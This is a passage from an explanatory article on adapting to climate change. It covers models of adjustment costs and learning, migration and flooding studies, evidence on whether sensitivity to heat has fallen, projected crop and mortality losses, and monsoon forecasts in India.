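At 0.027 °C a year and a lag of 30 years, the gap is about 0.8 °C. If the yearly loss grows with the square of the gap, it is *k*(*rL*)², where *k* is the yearly loss from a gap of 1 °C. Warming by *D* degrees takes *D* ÷ *r* years, so the total adjustment cost over that time is

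*k*(*rL*)² × (*D* ÷ *r*) = *kL*²*rD*

The table applies this to one degree of warming.

| Warming rate, °C per year | Lag, years | Gap, °C | Years to warm 1 °C | Total adjustment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | 30 | 0.81 | 37 | 24*k* |
| 0.0135 | 30 | 0.41 | 74 | 12*k* |
| 0.027 | 15 | 0.41 | 37 | 6*k* |
| 0.045 | 30 | 1.35 | 22 | 41*k* |

If a gap of 1 °C cost 1% of a year's income, the total cost in the first row would be about a quarter of one year's income, spread over 37 years.

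In this model, halving the warming rate halves the total adjustment cost, while halving the lag cuts it by three quarters. Faster adjustment therefore reduces that cost more than slowing the warming by the same proportion. Neither changes the equilibrium cost of living at the higher temperature, though slower warming postpones it. The adjustment cost ends about *L* years after the warming stops, but the equilibrium cost continues every year.

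### Where the model breaks down

The benefit of slower warming depends on the assumption that losses grow with the square of the gap. If they grow in proportion to the gap, the total is *kLD*, which doesn't contain the warming rate, so slower change would spread the same total loss over more years. Quiggin and Horowitz give a reason to expect losses to grow faster than the rate of warming, because slow change lets people replace assets as they wear out. But their result does not establish that losses grow with the square of the gap.

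Many structures also have a safety margin. A power line designed for summers 1 °C hotter than those of its time would lose nothing from the 0.81 °C gap in the first row but might fail at the 1.35 °C gap in the last row. A modest increase in the warming rate can therefore raise such losses from zero to a large amount.

A single lag hides large differences between people and between things. If buildings last 50 years and owners replace 2% of them each year, their average age is 25 years, but the oldest have twice the gap and four times the yearly loss of a 25-year-old building. A farmer, by contrast, may adjust a planting date after one bad season. A household that can't afford to change anything, even when warming is slow, has a lag that grows by a year every year, so its gap eventually equals all of the warming.

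The model also assumes a constant warming rate. Quiggin and Horowitz point out that uneven warming causes greater losses than steady warming at the same average rate if losses grow more than proportionally with the rate. The formula does not cover sudden regional changes.

### How long it takes to notice

Someone who relies only on local weather has to separate the trend from the noise. By the earlier formula for the error in a fitted trend, a trend of *r* reaches two standard errors when

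*n* = (48*s*² ÷ *r*²)^(1/3)

If local temperatures vary by 0.5 °C from year to year, with each year independent of the last, and the trend is 0.03 °C a year, *n* is about 24 years, by which time the area has warmed by 0.7 °C. Even then, the observer has only about an even chance of seeing a trend that passes the test, because noise is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it.

A slower trend takes longer to notice. At 0.015 °C a year, the same observer needs about 38 years, nearly a whole working life. Where temperatures vary by only 0.25 °C from year to year, as in parts of the tropics, a trend of 0.03 °C a year takes about 15 years to detect. Rainfall varies much more relative to its trend, so a farmer who relies only on the local rain gauge may never be able to tell whether the climate has changed.

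People can adapt without waiting for statistical proof. A farmer, for example, can try a new crop variety on one field because the old one has done badly for five years. The 24 years show how little people can learn from local weather alone, and how useful a forecast based on global evidence could be.

### Learning forwards and backwards

Moore compared two ways of learning from weather. A backward-looking learner expects next year's temperature to equal the average of the last 15 years. The midpoint of those 15 years is eight years before the year being predicted, so if temperatures rise steadily by 0.027 °C a year, this learner's expectations are always about 0.2 °C too low.

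A forward-looking learner assigns probabilities to whether the climate has begun to change, when the change started and how fast it is going, and updates them each year with Bayes' rule. At first this learner also falls behind, because a few warm years could be chance. Eventually the learner works out the trend and projects it forward, so the error shrinks towards zero.

Moore simulated both learners for 2010–2050, using temperature trends from 39 climate models and natural variability from another simulation. She measured the cost of learning in degrees, not money, as the typical gap between expected and true average temperature. Larger errors and earlier errors count for more, and each place counts according to its population. In a high-emission scenario the results were:

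| Learner | Typical gap, °C |
|---|---|
| Forward-looking | Less than 0.1 |
| Backward-looking, 15-year average | 0.16 |
| Never learns | 0.45 |

Moore calls these gaps "remarkably small". They support the optimistic side for decisions that people remake every year, such as which seed to plant. But she says the framework does not directly cover investments that last for many years. A builder needs to know the climate over the next 50 years, not just next year.

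The loss from a small error in belief also depends on the choices available. A farmer who can vary the planting date by a day at a time loses almost nothing from an error of 0.1 °C, because the date moves only slightly away from the best one. But when the choice is between keeping an orchard and clearing it, the same error may delay the decision by years. Moore cites theoretical work by Guo and Costello in which such discontinuous choices can cause losses with no upper limit.

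To see how people learn, Moore had 145 Americans play an online game in which they chose each turn between a crop that did better in the original climate and one that did better in a warmer climate. The weather followed a fixed distribution for 10 turns, and then the climate warmed steadily for 40. Players saw only the result of each turn. The best time to switch crops was turn 17 for 97 players and turn 29 for the other 48.

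Players switched an average of 12.1 turns late in the early version and 6.6 turns late in the late version. This fits forward-looking learning, because forward-looking players would switch with less delay when they had more time to recognise the trend, while backward-looking players would be about equally late in both versions.

The evidence is only suggestive. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a test for improvement alone (p = 0.035), but not in a test for a difference in either direction (p = 0.07). Both groups also switched late, although changing crops was free and 50 seasons took less than ten minutes. A real farmer might see 40 harvests in a lifetime and have to buy new equipment to switch.

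Official rules may be updated more slowly than people adjust their expectations. Moore notes that US crop insurance typically uses a farm's average yield over the previous 10 years, and that planners may define a flood zone from historical floods. If the flood record goes back 50 years, its average reflects the climate of about 25 years ago. A farmer or builder who has noticed the trend may still have to follow rules based on past conditions.

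### When waiting makes sense

Uncertainty can make it reasonable to do nothing for a while. Quiggin and Horowitz describe farmers who, after a run of dry seasons, must decide whether to keep investing or sell up and leave. Selling will have been an expensive mistake if the rain returns, but those who stay will wish they had left earlier if the climate has changed for good.

A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the change is permanent, *c* the yearly loss from staying if it is, *M* the cost of having left for nothing, and *T* the number of years until the farmer knows. Waiting is cheaper on average if

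*p* × *c* × *T* < (1 − *p*) × *M*

Suppose a farmer faces an even chance that a change in climate is permanent, staying on ruined land costs $10,000 a year, and leaving needlessly costs $100,000. Waiting to find out is cheaper on average than leaving now if the answer will be clear within 10 years. If it takes 24 years, the expected cost is $120,000 for waiting and $50,000 for leaving now. A forecast that raises the probability of permanent change from 50% to 90% cuts the longest sensible wait from 10 years to about one. If the forecast can't improve on an even chance, the farmer has to learn from the weather whether the change is permanent.

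The calculation assumes that the farmer can still afford to leave once the answer is known. A poor family may use up its savings while it waits and then be unable to leave. Waiting can also cause lasting losses when something needs replacing now. If the owner of a worn-out house rebuilds for the old climate because the new one is uncertain, that house will stand for another 50 years. The owner might do better to pay a little more for a design that is easy to change later.

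Starting early also helps when small steps cost less than one big one. *Estimating the Consequences of Climate Change from Variation in Weather* (Lemoine, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of response to heat or drought. Investing in new equipment is easier in stages, so people adapt more to a lasting change than to a single hot year. By contrast, pumping groundwater saves this year's crop but makes pumping more expensive next year, so farmers can't keep it up indefinitely.

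Lemoine tested this with output and temperature in US counties from 2001 to 2019. Earlier years' temperatures still affected output, in a pattern that looked more like gradual investment than a shrinking reserve. The usual method, which extends the effect of one hot year to a hotter climate, gave losses of 8 to 12% by the end of the century under high emissions. When Lemoine allowed for the later cost of short-run responses, the losses were at least 12 to 20% in three of four regions, and the estimate for the fourth was very uncertain. He could not measure the savings from acting ahead of a lasting change, because useful forecasts of a whole year's local weather don't yet exist. Good local climate forecasts might therefore prevent some of this loss.

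### What an imperfect forecast is worth

Forecasts matter most for things that last, and they don't have to be very precise to help. Take the buildings that last 50 years, with ages spread evenly from new to 50. If builders always design for the climate of the year in which they build, the average squared gap across all buildings is

*r*² × 50² ÷ 3 = 833*r*²

If they design for the climate they expect 25 years later, a building starts out suited to a warmer climate than it has, fits well in middle age and is 25 years behind at the end. With a perfect forecast the average squared gap falls to 208*r*², a quarter as much. If builders expect a rate *f* when the true rate is *r*, it is

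208*r*² + 625(*r* − *f*)²

The two rates in the next table are the lowest and highest estimates of the current global rate.

| True rate, °C per year | Forecast rate | Reduction in adjustment cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | 0.027 | 75% |
| 0.027 | 0.045 | 42% |
| 0.045 | 0.027 | 63% |
| 0.045 | 0.045 | 75% |

Under these assumptions, a forecast is better than none if it gets the direction of change right and its rate is less than double the true rate. The dispute over whether the world is warming at 0.27 or 0.45 °C per decade therefore affects how much builders can save, but it doesn't justify designing for the past climate.

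Rain is different, because models often disagree about whether a region will become wetter or drier. A builder who prepared for a wetter climate but got an equal shift towards a drier one would have more than three times the adjustment cost of one who had ignored the forecast. Where the direction of change is uncertain, designs that work in both cases make more sense.

The calculation treats too much preparation and too little as equally bad. But people may die if a sea wall is half a metre too low, whereas building it half a metre too high wastes concrete. This is a reason to plan for the upper part of the range, so the width of the range matters more than it appears to in the table.

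### If people move away from the sea

Unlike the models discussed so far, the one in *Evaluating the Economic Cost of Coastal Flooding* (Desmet, Kopp and colleagues, 2021) includes migration. It divides the world into 64,800 cells, each one degree of latitude by one of longitude, and simulates the economy to 2200 along 40 possible paths of sea-level rise. In the medium-emission scenario, the median rise is about 1.3 metres by 2200. As the sea covers land in the model, people move inland at a cost, and firms in the growing places invest more in new technology.

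| Assumption | Loss of world GDP in 2200 |
|---|---|
| People move, and innovation grows where they settle | 0.11% |
| People move, but innovation does not respond | About 1.5% |
| Nobody moves because of flooding | About 4.5% |

Relocation alone removes two thirds of the loss. The rest of the improvement depends on a more speculative effect, in which people forced to leave the coast make other cities more inventive.

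Desmet and colleagues also tested the argument that buildings wear out before the sea reaches them. They estimated that the present value of flooded housing in the United States is 0.10% of GDP if houses lose 2.5% of their value each year, and 0.11% if they lose 1%. Henderson and Cochrane are therefore right that a slowly rising sea destroys little housing value in a rich country with plenty of higher ground.

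By 2100, about 0.6% of the world's population lives in a different cell from the one it would have lived in without flooding. That is nearly 50 million people at today's population. The GDP figures still include most of their income because they earn it elsewhere.

The model covers only permanent flooding at high tide. It leaves out storm floods, which would drive people out earlier, and dikes, which would let them stay longer. Without dikes, part of the Netherlands floods as soon as the simulation starts.

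### How free is the movement?

Desmet and colleagues account for barriers to moving, which they estimated from population changes between 2000 and 2005. If a place became much more productive but few people moved in, they inferred that it was hard to enter. Their figures therefore include some of the effect of the immigration laws of those years.

The model, however, lets anyone who would gain enough move to any country by accepting a loss of well-being. In reality, countries can refuse migrants entry, and some people can't afford the journey. By 2200, the model projects 12% fewer people in Bangladesh and 15% fewer in Vietnam than there would be without flooding. Because it keeps world population fixed, those people live in other countries, which would have to let them in.

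To test this assumption, Desmet and colleagues raised the parameter for moving costs by 25%. The present value of lost GDP rose from 0.19% to 0.23%, but the loss of well-being fell slightly because fewer people crowded into the places that receive migrants. When nobody could move at all, the loss of well-being was up to five times larger. Neither test covers a world in which Bangladeshis can move within Bangladesh but not abroad, which lies somewhere between the two and matters most for trapped populations.

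Trade can replace some migration. If a region can no longer grow enough food, its people can specialise in something else and import food. In the flooding model, lower trade costs reduced the loss of GDP from 0.19% to 0.14%. But *Trade to adapt* (Desmet, 2025) warns that freer trade can also keep more people in unproductive places by giving them less reason to leave.

### If people see it coming

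The United States is an easier test because its residents can move between states without permission. *Anticipating Climate Change Across the United States* (Bilal and Rossi-Hansberg, 2023) models the country's 3,143 counties, with workers who can move at a cost and investors who decide where to build. In the model, everyone knows from 2025 how the climate will change. The world warms by 3 °C between 2025 and 2100, or 0.4 °C per decade, which is at the top of the range for the High scenario in CMIP7.

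In the version revised in October 2025, workers lose the equivalent of 2.8% of their consumption on average, or 4% if nobody can move in response to climate change. In the worst-hit coastal counties, losses are 5 to 9% when people can move and 25 to 50% when they can't, so a national average would hide most of the harm from being unable to leave.

The effect of migration on the average depends on how the model is solved. Bilal and Rossi-Hansberg solve it approximately, by starting from one stable state of the economy and estimating small departures from it. In earlier drafts, they started from today's economy and found that migration hardly changed the total cost. They now start from the economy after warming, which they consider more accurate because it captures people's response to permanent change. The direction of the new result is plausible, but the figure is not a firm estimate because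 it changes so much with the solution method.

They also removed foresight, so that people responded to the climate they had already experienced and expected no further warming. Movement between counties was 41% lower by 2050, and losses became more unequal. The paper puts the increase in inequality between counties at 38% in its introduction and 23% in its detailed results. The average loss barely changed, because relative gains in other counties offset the larger losses in exposed ones. Foresight therefore mainly protects people in the places at greatest risk, and a national average barely reflects that benefit.

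Storms cause about 60% of workers' losses in this model. This weakens the argument that capital has time to wear out, because a storm can destroy a house early even if the average climate changes slowly enough for the house to reach the end of its life. Bilal and Rossi-Hansberg estimate that a storm of the kind that used to hit a coastal county once in 50 years destroys about 30% of the county's capital, as much as four years of normal wear. Such storms became about four times as likely in coastal counties as the world warmed by 1 °C over the past century.

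People may also adjust less smoothly than the models with foresight assume because they keep building in exposed places. When investors in the model don't foresee further warming, they go on building in counties that will deteriorate. The extra buildings keep housing cheap and wages high, so workers stay too. Public works could have a similar effect, and Bilal and Rossi-Hansberg cite Clare Balboni's *In Harm's Way?* (2021) on infrastructure investment and the persistence of coastal cities. The argument from slow change depends on a 50-year wait, which restarts with each new house in an exposed place, since a house built on low ground in 2030 may well still be standing in 2080.

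## Checking whether adaptation has reduced harm so far

Models can describe how people might adapt, but we need records of past harm to tell whether they have. Crop yields have risen and fewer people die in natural disasters, even though the world has warmed. Yet economists have found little sign that an extra degree of heat does less damage than it did decades ago. These findings can both be true because the first is about overall outcomes and the second is about the effect of additional heat.

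### Total harm and sensitivity

Total harm is everything people lose in a year, such as all the deaths in a city. Sensitivity is the extra harm from a fixed amount of extra heat, rain or wind, such as how many more people die on a 35 °C day than on a 20 °C day.

In a hypothetical city of a million people, better medicine cuts deaths from causes other than heat by a third over 50 years, while the number of hot days doubles. At both the start and the end of that period, ten more people die on a hot day than on a mild one.

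| | 50 years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from other causes | 10,950 (30 a day) | 7,300 (20 a day) |
| Hot days in the year | 10 | 20 |
| Extra deaths per hot day | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths caused by heat | 100 | 200 |
| All deaths | 11,050 | 7,500 |

Heat now kills twice as many people and sensitivity did not change, but total deaths fell by 32%. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row might wrongly conclude that the city had adapted well to heat.

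Sensitivity can also be measured relative to average daily deaths. That average has fallen, so a hot day now raises the city's deaths by half, up from a third. By this measure the city has become more sensitive, although a hot day kills as many people as before.

### Half a century of sensitivity

The broadest test of sensitivity so far comes from Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?*. They collected records of harvests, deaths, incomes, crime, conflict and storm damage, each covering at least 20 years and some more than 50. In its simplest form, their model for each place and year is

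outcome = (sensitivity in that decade × temperature) + fixed effect of the place + effect of the year + noise

With a fixed effect for each county, researchers compare a county's hot years with its own cooler years, so a county that is always poor does not distort the result. The year effect removes anything that hit all places at once, such as a recession. The model allows sensitivity to heat to differ between decades, so researchers can check whether it has fallen.

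Many of the relationships are curved. For example, both very cold and very hot days kill people, so a degree of warming reduces deaths in January and increases them in July. Burke and colleagues therefore calculated the effect of one extra degree at every temperature and averaged it over the temperatures people experienced. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with randomly redrawn sets of places to see whether chance could explain a change between decades.

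| Change in sensitivity | Number of outcomes | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of climate fell | 6 | US maize, European wheat, European deaths, US income, US violent crime, US deaths from injury |
| Harm per unit of climate rose | 5 | Include Brazilian maize and soybeans, African civil conflict and US suicide |
| No statistically clear change | 10 | Include world farm productivity and most other crops |

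Ten of the 21 outcomes are unclear because their error ranges are wide enough to include a meaningful improvement or a meaningful decline. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that adaptation failed in 15 of the 21 cases.

Some of the six improvements are also weaker than they look. US maize became less sensitive early in the record, but its sensitivity has fallen little since. The effect of heat on US violent crime fell by about a third after the 1980s, but has levelled off in the last 20 years. In Europe, extreme heat has become less deadly and extreme cold slightly more deadly, according to weekly death records. Both changes make a degree of warming look less harmful, so both count as adaptation under this method, even though deadlier cold is a harm.

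Progress in reducing heat deaths can also reverse. In the United States, a day at 30 or 35 °C killed fewer and fewer people until the 2000s, but in the most recent decade it killed more than in either of the previous two decades. In France, deaths became far less sensitive to heat after a heatwave killed thousands of people in August 2003. But they had been unusually sensitive before, and the improvement only brought France level with the rest of Europe.

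All the death records in the study come from the United States and Europe. The study therefore can't show whether people have become better at surviving heat in countries like Pakistan and Niger, where most of the future deaths will probably occur.

### Why sensitivity might not fall

Rising sensitivity does not always mean that adaptation has failed. A farmer who sows maize more densely harvests more in a good year but has more to lose in a drought. Crop insurance also raises sensitivity, because an insured farmer has less reason to prepare for bad years. Burke and colleagues also consider whether poor weather records could make earlier decades look less sensitive than they were, which would exaggerate the increase. They think this is unlikely for most outcomes but may explain part of the increase in Brazil.

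In other cases, people may already be adapting as much as they can afford. Poor households in the United States often run their air conditioning less on hot days because of the cost. Sensitivity will fall only if protection becomes cheaper, people become richer, or they learn that they are at greater risk than they thought.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to perceived risk. *The Return to Adaptation in a Changing Climate* estimates the disaster risk that people in each country would have perceived, based on how recently other disasters had struck. Extreme weather did less damage to economic growth when disasters came in clusters and perceived risk was high. This is consistent with adaptation that works but depends on recent experience, which is a poor guide once heatwaves exceed anything in living memory.

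Direct evidence of large-scale adaptation is scarce. *A systematic global stocktake of evidence on human adaptation to climate change* screened more than 48,000 articles and found 1,682 that documented people adapting. Most of the adaptation in those articles was fragmented, local and incremental. Such an inventory misses people who adapt unintentionally, for example by buying an air conditioner to sleep better, but the sensitivity estimates include them.

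### A longer American record

Fifty years may be too short to see much adaptation. In *Adapting to the Weather*, Hoyt Bleakley and Sok Chul Hong (2017) studied how weather affected farming and individual productivity in the United States from 1860 to 2000. They found that hotter and wetter weather did considerable harm early in that period and much less in recent decades. Burke and colleagues accept earlier research showing that heat became much less deadly for Americans over the 20th century, partly because of air conditioning.

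A society can greatly reduce its sensitivity to weather, but the United States took several generations to do so and became very rich over that time. At today's rate, the world would warm by 3.8 °C in 140 years. Poor countries could adapt faster because air conditioners and hardier seeds already exist, if they have the money and electricity to use them.

### Does development outrun the climate?

Matthew Burgess, Patrick Brown, Matthew Kahn and Roger Pielke replied to Burke and colleagues in the preprint on adaptation optimism that Pielke summarises. In *Economic development is key to addressing climate change*, Burgess explains that they divide the change in any outcome into three parts:

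change in outcome = (sensitivity to climate × rate of climate change) + (sensitivity to income × rate of income growth) + everything else

They find the second part is usually much larger than the first, often by a factor of ten or more. Even if an outcome becomes more sensitive to climate, it still improves because people are getting richer. Their main example is global cereal yields.

Brown gives figures for Brazilian soybeans, one of the crops that Burke and colleagues found had become more sensitive. The losses in tonnes follow from his yields.

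| | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Yield in a normal season, tonnes per hectare | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Yield in a season 1 °C hotter | 1.42 | 2.67 |
| Loss, tonnes per hectare | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Loss, as a share of the normal yield | 5% | 11% |

The normal yield rose by about 19% per decade. If Brazil's farmland warmed by 0.3 °C per decade and yields fell 11% per degree, warming would reduce yields by about 3% per decade. In this case, the gains from development and technology were therefore about six times as large as the loss from warming.

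Brown argues that Burke and colleagues find worse adaptation here only because they measure losses against a rising average, and that a hot season does no more damage in absolute terms than it did 50 years ago. Brown is partly right, because a hot season now produces 88% more soybeans than one did in the 1970s, and the size of the harvest is what matters to people who need to eat. But the loss in tonnes has quadrupled, so the absolute damage from a hot season has also grown.

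The objection is also weaker for deaths. Burke and colleagues measure how much a hot day changes the death rate itself, not how large that change is as a share of ordinary deaths. Their method would show unchanged sensitivity in the imaginary city, so better medicine would not make the city look worse adapted.

### The reply answers a different question

Burgess and his co-authors ask whether people's lives are improving, while Burke and colleagues ask how much harm another degree of warming would do. Both define adaptation broadly enough to include the effects of rising income, so their disagreement isn't about whether development counts as adaptation.

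Excess deaths from warming are the difference between actual deaths and the deaths that would have occurred without it. Suppose a country's death rate falls from 1,000 to 600 per 100,000 people, but would have fallen to 590 without warming. Warming still kills 10 people in every 100,000, even though the death rate has fallen by 40%. A good trend can justify optimism about how people will live in 2100, but it can't show that the harm from warming is small.

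Burgess objects that such comparisons make no sense because economic development raises both yields and emissions, so a world with the same development but no warming never existed. This fairly describes the past, when growth relied largely on coal and oil. It is less convincing for the future, since Burgess himself recommends cheap renewable energy and greater efficiency, which would allow growth with less warming.

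The reply is most useful as a warning that a country slowing its economy to cut emissions could lose more lives to poverty than it saves from the weather, especially in the short term. But under the reply's formula, people whose incomes do not grow get no protection from development.

Pielke considers a case in which damage and death rates from climate hazards fall by 0.5% for every 1% rise in income per person. On that assumption, income per person would have to quadruple to offset a doubling of the hazard. Quadrupling it in 40 years would take growth of 3.5% a year. Some Asian countries have grown that fast, but many African countries have not.

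Niger is an exception to the optimistic trend. According to the Center for Global Development, its cereal yields per acre are lower than in the early 1960s, partly because of climate change. The think tank cites an estimate that warming may already have reduced farm productivity in such countries by 40% or more, compared with a world without climate change. This is a high estimate, and other causes, such as farming on poorer land, may also have held yields down. Either way, development in Niger has not been fast enough to offset the effects of warming. Its record supports the view that poor countries badly need growth, but also shows that growth is not guaranteed.

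### Crop losses with adaptation included

*Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) is the best recent forecast of crop losses. Hultgren and colleagues used harvest records from 12,658 regions for six staple crops that supply two thirds of the world's crop calories. They assumed that farmers with similar climates, incomes and irrigation make similar decisions. If a hot day did less damage in a hot region than in an equally rich cool one, they treated the difference as adaptation, and expected that as the cool region warmed, it would adapt in the same way.

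Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt* estimates that each degree of global warming lowers food production by 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of current consumption. Warming would reduce yields by about 8% by 2050, almost regardless of emissions. By 2100, the loss would be 24% if emissions kept rising and 11% if they fell rapidly. These estimates all account for adaptation by farmers.

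Adaptation and income growth together remove 23% of the losses in 2050 and 34% by the end of the century under high emissions, but only 6% and 12% under moderate emissions. News reports usually give the high-emissions figures, although the highest emissions scenarios have become implausible.

Adaptation also helps some crops much more than others. By 2100, under high emissions, it removes 79% of the losses for rice and has no statistically clear effect for wheat.

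Older simulations showed a larger benefit from adaptation. *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change*, which combines simulations of four major crops, gives an average loss of 11% without adaptation and 4.6% with it. If the two averages are comparable, adaptation removes nearly 60% of the loss. Modellers can assume that farmers change seed and planting dates as soon as doing so is profitable. Hultgren and colleagues instead measured what real farmers had done, which is a better guide to what they will do, although it can't account for heat-tolerant varieties that nobody has bred yet.

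Both rich and poor regions lose crops. With very high emissions, yields drop by 41% in today's rich breadbaskets, such as the American Midwest, where the climate has been so favourable that farmers have had little practice with heat. They drop by 28% in the poorest regions, largely because cassava is badly damaged, and by about 18% in many hot regions in between. A rich country can lose two fifths of its maize and still buy food, but when it exports less grain, prices rise everywhere, and a family that spends half its income on food has to eat less.

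These percentages are relative to a future without further warming, so they do not mean that farmers will harvest less than today. Yields would have to rise by 32% for other reasons by 2100, or about 0.4% a year, to cancel a 24% loss. Soybean yields in Brazil grew several times faster than that, but cereal yields in Niger are lower than they were 60 years ago.

### Deaths from heat and cold with adaptation included

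*Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* (Carleton, Jina and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard estimates of deaths from temperature. It combines daily local temperatures with records of 399 million deaths from countries with 55% of the world's people. Both income and experience with heat reduced the danger. For example, old people in Houston are much less likely to die on a hot day than old people in Seattle, which is also rich but rarely hot.

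They then projected deaths in 2100 under a high-emissions scenario with 4.5 °C of warming, and added the two kinds of protection in turn.

| Assumption | Extra deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| People stay as rich and as adapted as today | 221 |
| Incomes grow | 104 |
| Incomes grow and people adapt to the new climate | 73 |

Carleton and colleagues project that income growth will prevent 53% of the deaths otherwise expected from warming, and that adaptation to the new climate will prevent another 14%. The remaining third is about as many deaths as all infectious diseases caused when the study was written. People also have to pay for the protection, and converting this cost into an equivalent number of deaths brings the total burden to 85 per 100,000 people.

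Under a moderate scenario with 2.4 °C of warming, the total burden is 84% smaller, or about 14 per 100,000. The range of results is wide enough that temperature might cause fewer deaths overall, because fewer people would die of cold. The scenario therefore affects the total burden more than adaptation within it does.

The global average combines very different outcomes for rich and poor countries. In the high scenario, annual deaths rise by 107 per 100,000 in today's low-income countries and fall by 25 per 100,000 in high-income countries. Rich countries spend nearly three times as much on adapting as poor ones, so their losses are mainly higher electricity bills rather than deaths.

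Hultgren and Carleton and their colleagues both infer how people will adapt over time from differences between places, as if Accra would handle heat like Houston once it became as rich. The sensitivity record calls that assumption into question. Houston's resilience may have taken decades of building, wiring and changes in habit, and Burke and colleagues warn that adaptation inferred this way could take much longer to appear than the projections assume. If so, deaths will be higher than projected for any given level of income and warming, at least for a few decades.

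### Newer estimates of deaths

*Adaptation Roadmap* (Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone, 2026) updated the projection for a more plausible path, on which warming since pre-industrial times reaches 2.1 °C in 2050 and about 3 °C by 2100. It projects about 430,000 additional deaths a year by 2050, after subtracting the deaths that warmer winters prevent. About 391,000 of these would occur in lower-income countries and 39,000 in higher-income countries, although the two groups have roughly equal populations.

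Wealth affects projected deaths even among places with similar climates. Djibouti and Kuwait are similarly hot, but deaths are projected to rise by 55 per 100,000 people in Djibouti and by 25 in Kuwait, which is richer. Faisalabad, Pakistan, is projected to have 9,400 more deaths a year, compared with 600 more in Phoenix, Arizona.

These figures already assume that incomes grow. Grover-Kopec and colleagues estimate that this growth prevents about 9 deaths per 100,000 people, or roughly 800,000 a year in a world of 9 billion. Without it, the death toll would be about three times as high. They also say seven times, which does not fit their other figures. Income growth is therefore the most effective protection in the projection, as Burgess and his co-authors would expect, and the remaining deaths are concentrated where income growth is weakest.

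A later study from the same group looked at access to cooling. Climate Impact Lab's *Climate change to claim 430,000 lives a year by 2050* says rich countries will install more air conditioning in response to heat, while millions of people elsewhere can't get or afford the electricity for it. Dawn's *Lack of access to cooling to amplify heat deaths in Pakistan* reports that 676 million people across 18 countries live in areas with extreme heat and a lack of cooling. Warming could kill as many as 377,000 people a year there, equal to almost nine tenths of the net global total.

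Estimates for the present can look higher than the forecast for 2050. Global Issues' *Record heat-related deaths in 2023, WHO-partnered report finds* (2026) reports 710,000 heat deaths in 2023, the latest figure from the Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health. The review attributes more than 70% of them, or about 500,000, to human-caused warming. This is compatible with the forecast because the Lancet figure counts only heat deaths, while the forecast subtracts the cold deaths that warming prevents and measures change since 2001–2010, when the world had already warmed considerably.

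Heat also kills many people in rich countries. In *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues estimate that heat killed 50,391 people in 854 European cities in the summer of 2026, and that about two thirds of them would have survived without human-caused warming. They did not count these deaths but calculated them from temperatures and the known relationship between heat and deaths in each city. If Europeans have recently become better at coping with heat, the true number is lower.

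Europe's current precautions may not be enough for hotter summers. *Current adaptations will hardly reduce mortality in Europe from future heat waves* (ten Brinke, 2026) describes a study that simulated the weather patterns of five past heatwaves, including August 2003, in today's climate and at 2, 3 and 4 °C of global warming. As the title indicates, these precautions would prevent few of the deaths.

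### Fewer people die in disasters

The long-run fall in disaster deaths is the best evidence for optimism. The WMO's 2021 atlas of weather disasters shows reported deaths falling from more than 50,000 a year in the 1970s to fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s. World population grew by about 80% over that period, so the death rate fell by more than three quarters.

In *Climate Change Adaptation Optimism*, Kahn traces his interest in adaptation to a 2005 paper on disaster deaths, and he has argued since then that economic growth and free markets help people adapt. Better protection can reduce harm quickly. Louisiana improved its levees and warning systems after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and Burgess credits these improvements with reducing the harm from Hurricane Ida in 2021. Cutting the state's emissions to zero would have done almost nothing to protect it from Ida.

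But this trend is a poor guide to total deaths from warming, because disaster records leave out most deaths from heat. The Lancet Countdown's estimate of heat deaths in 2023 is more than 35 times the yearly number of disaster deaths in the 2010s.

Disaster records also leave out deaths that come later. Burke and colleagues found that death rates in American states stay higher for up to 15 years after a tropical cyclone, probably because storms disrupt health care and make people poorer. This delayed toll has changed little since the 1950s. Warnings and evacuation prevent drownings, but not the loss of jobs and medical care that can follow a storm.

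Annual disaster deaths cannot keep falling by as many either. They have fallen by about 30,000, from 50,000 to 20,000, so even perfect protection could now prevent only another 20,000 a year. The fall is too large and too widespread to be mostly luck, but a single cyclone or drought can kill hundreds of thousands of people, so the average of a quiet decade understates the risk.

### Forecasts as a form of adaptation

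Good forecasts are one of the cheapest ways to reduce sensitivity. Burke and colleagues cite evidence that better temperature forecasts prevent deaths and better hurricane forecasts reduce damage. For farmers, the most valuable forecast is often of when the rains will start, because sowing too early risks losing the seed and sowing too late wastes part of the growing season.

Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues tested such a forecast in *Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation*. They randomly divided 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana into three groups. Farmers in one group received a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, those in another received insurance, and the rest received neither. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land and spent less on some supplies, while those who learned that the rains would come earlier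 spent more. Because the villages were assigned at random, the forecast very probably caused these differences. Insurance also led farmers to invest more, but it didn't help them judge which years were worth investing in.

India has since tried this on a far larger scale. In 2025, its agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, made with artificial intelligence (AI), up to four weeks ahead. The monsoon arrived early that year and then stalled, and the forecasts predicted the pause. In government phone surveys in two states, between about a third and a half of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because the surveys relied on self-reports and had no comparison group. The program shows that forecasts can reach many people cheaply, but it does not yet show how much they raised harvests.

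Public forecasts may be especially valuable in poor countries. VoxDev's *Climate adaptation* suggests that governments could get high returns from investing in forecasts where insurance markets are undeveloped.

An accurate monsoon forecast doesn't show that anyone can predict the climate of 2080. A seasonal forecast starts from the current state of the ocean and atmosphere, and forecasters can compare it with what happened a few weeks later and improve it every year. A century-scale forecast depends on future emissions and the climate's response to them, and nobody can check it in time to use the result. A farmer can use a monsoon forecast to choose a sowing date, but it won't help an engineer decide how large a reservoir to build. A seasonal forecast reduces the harm from a bad year even if the long-term forecast for the region is wrong.

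### Paying for it

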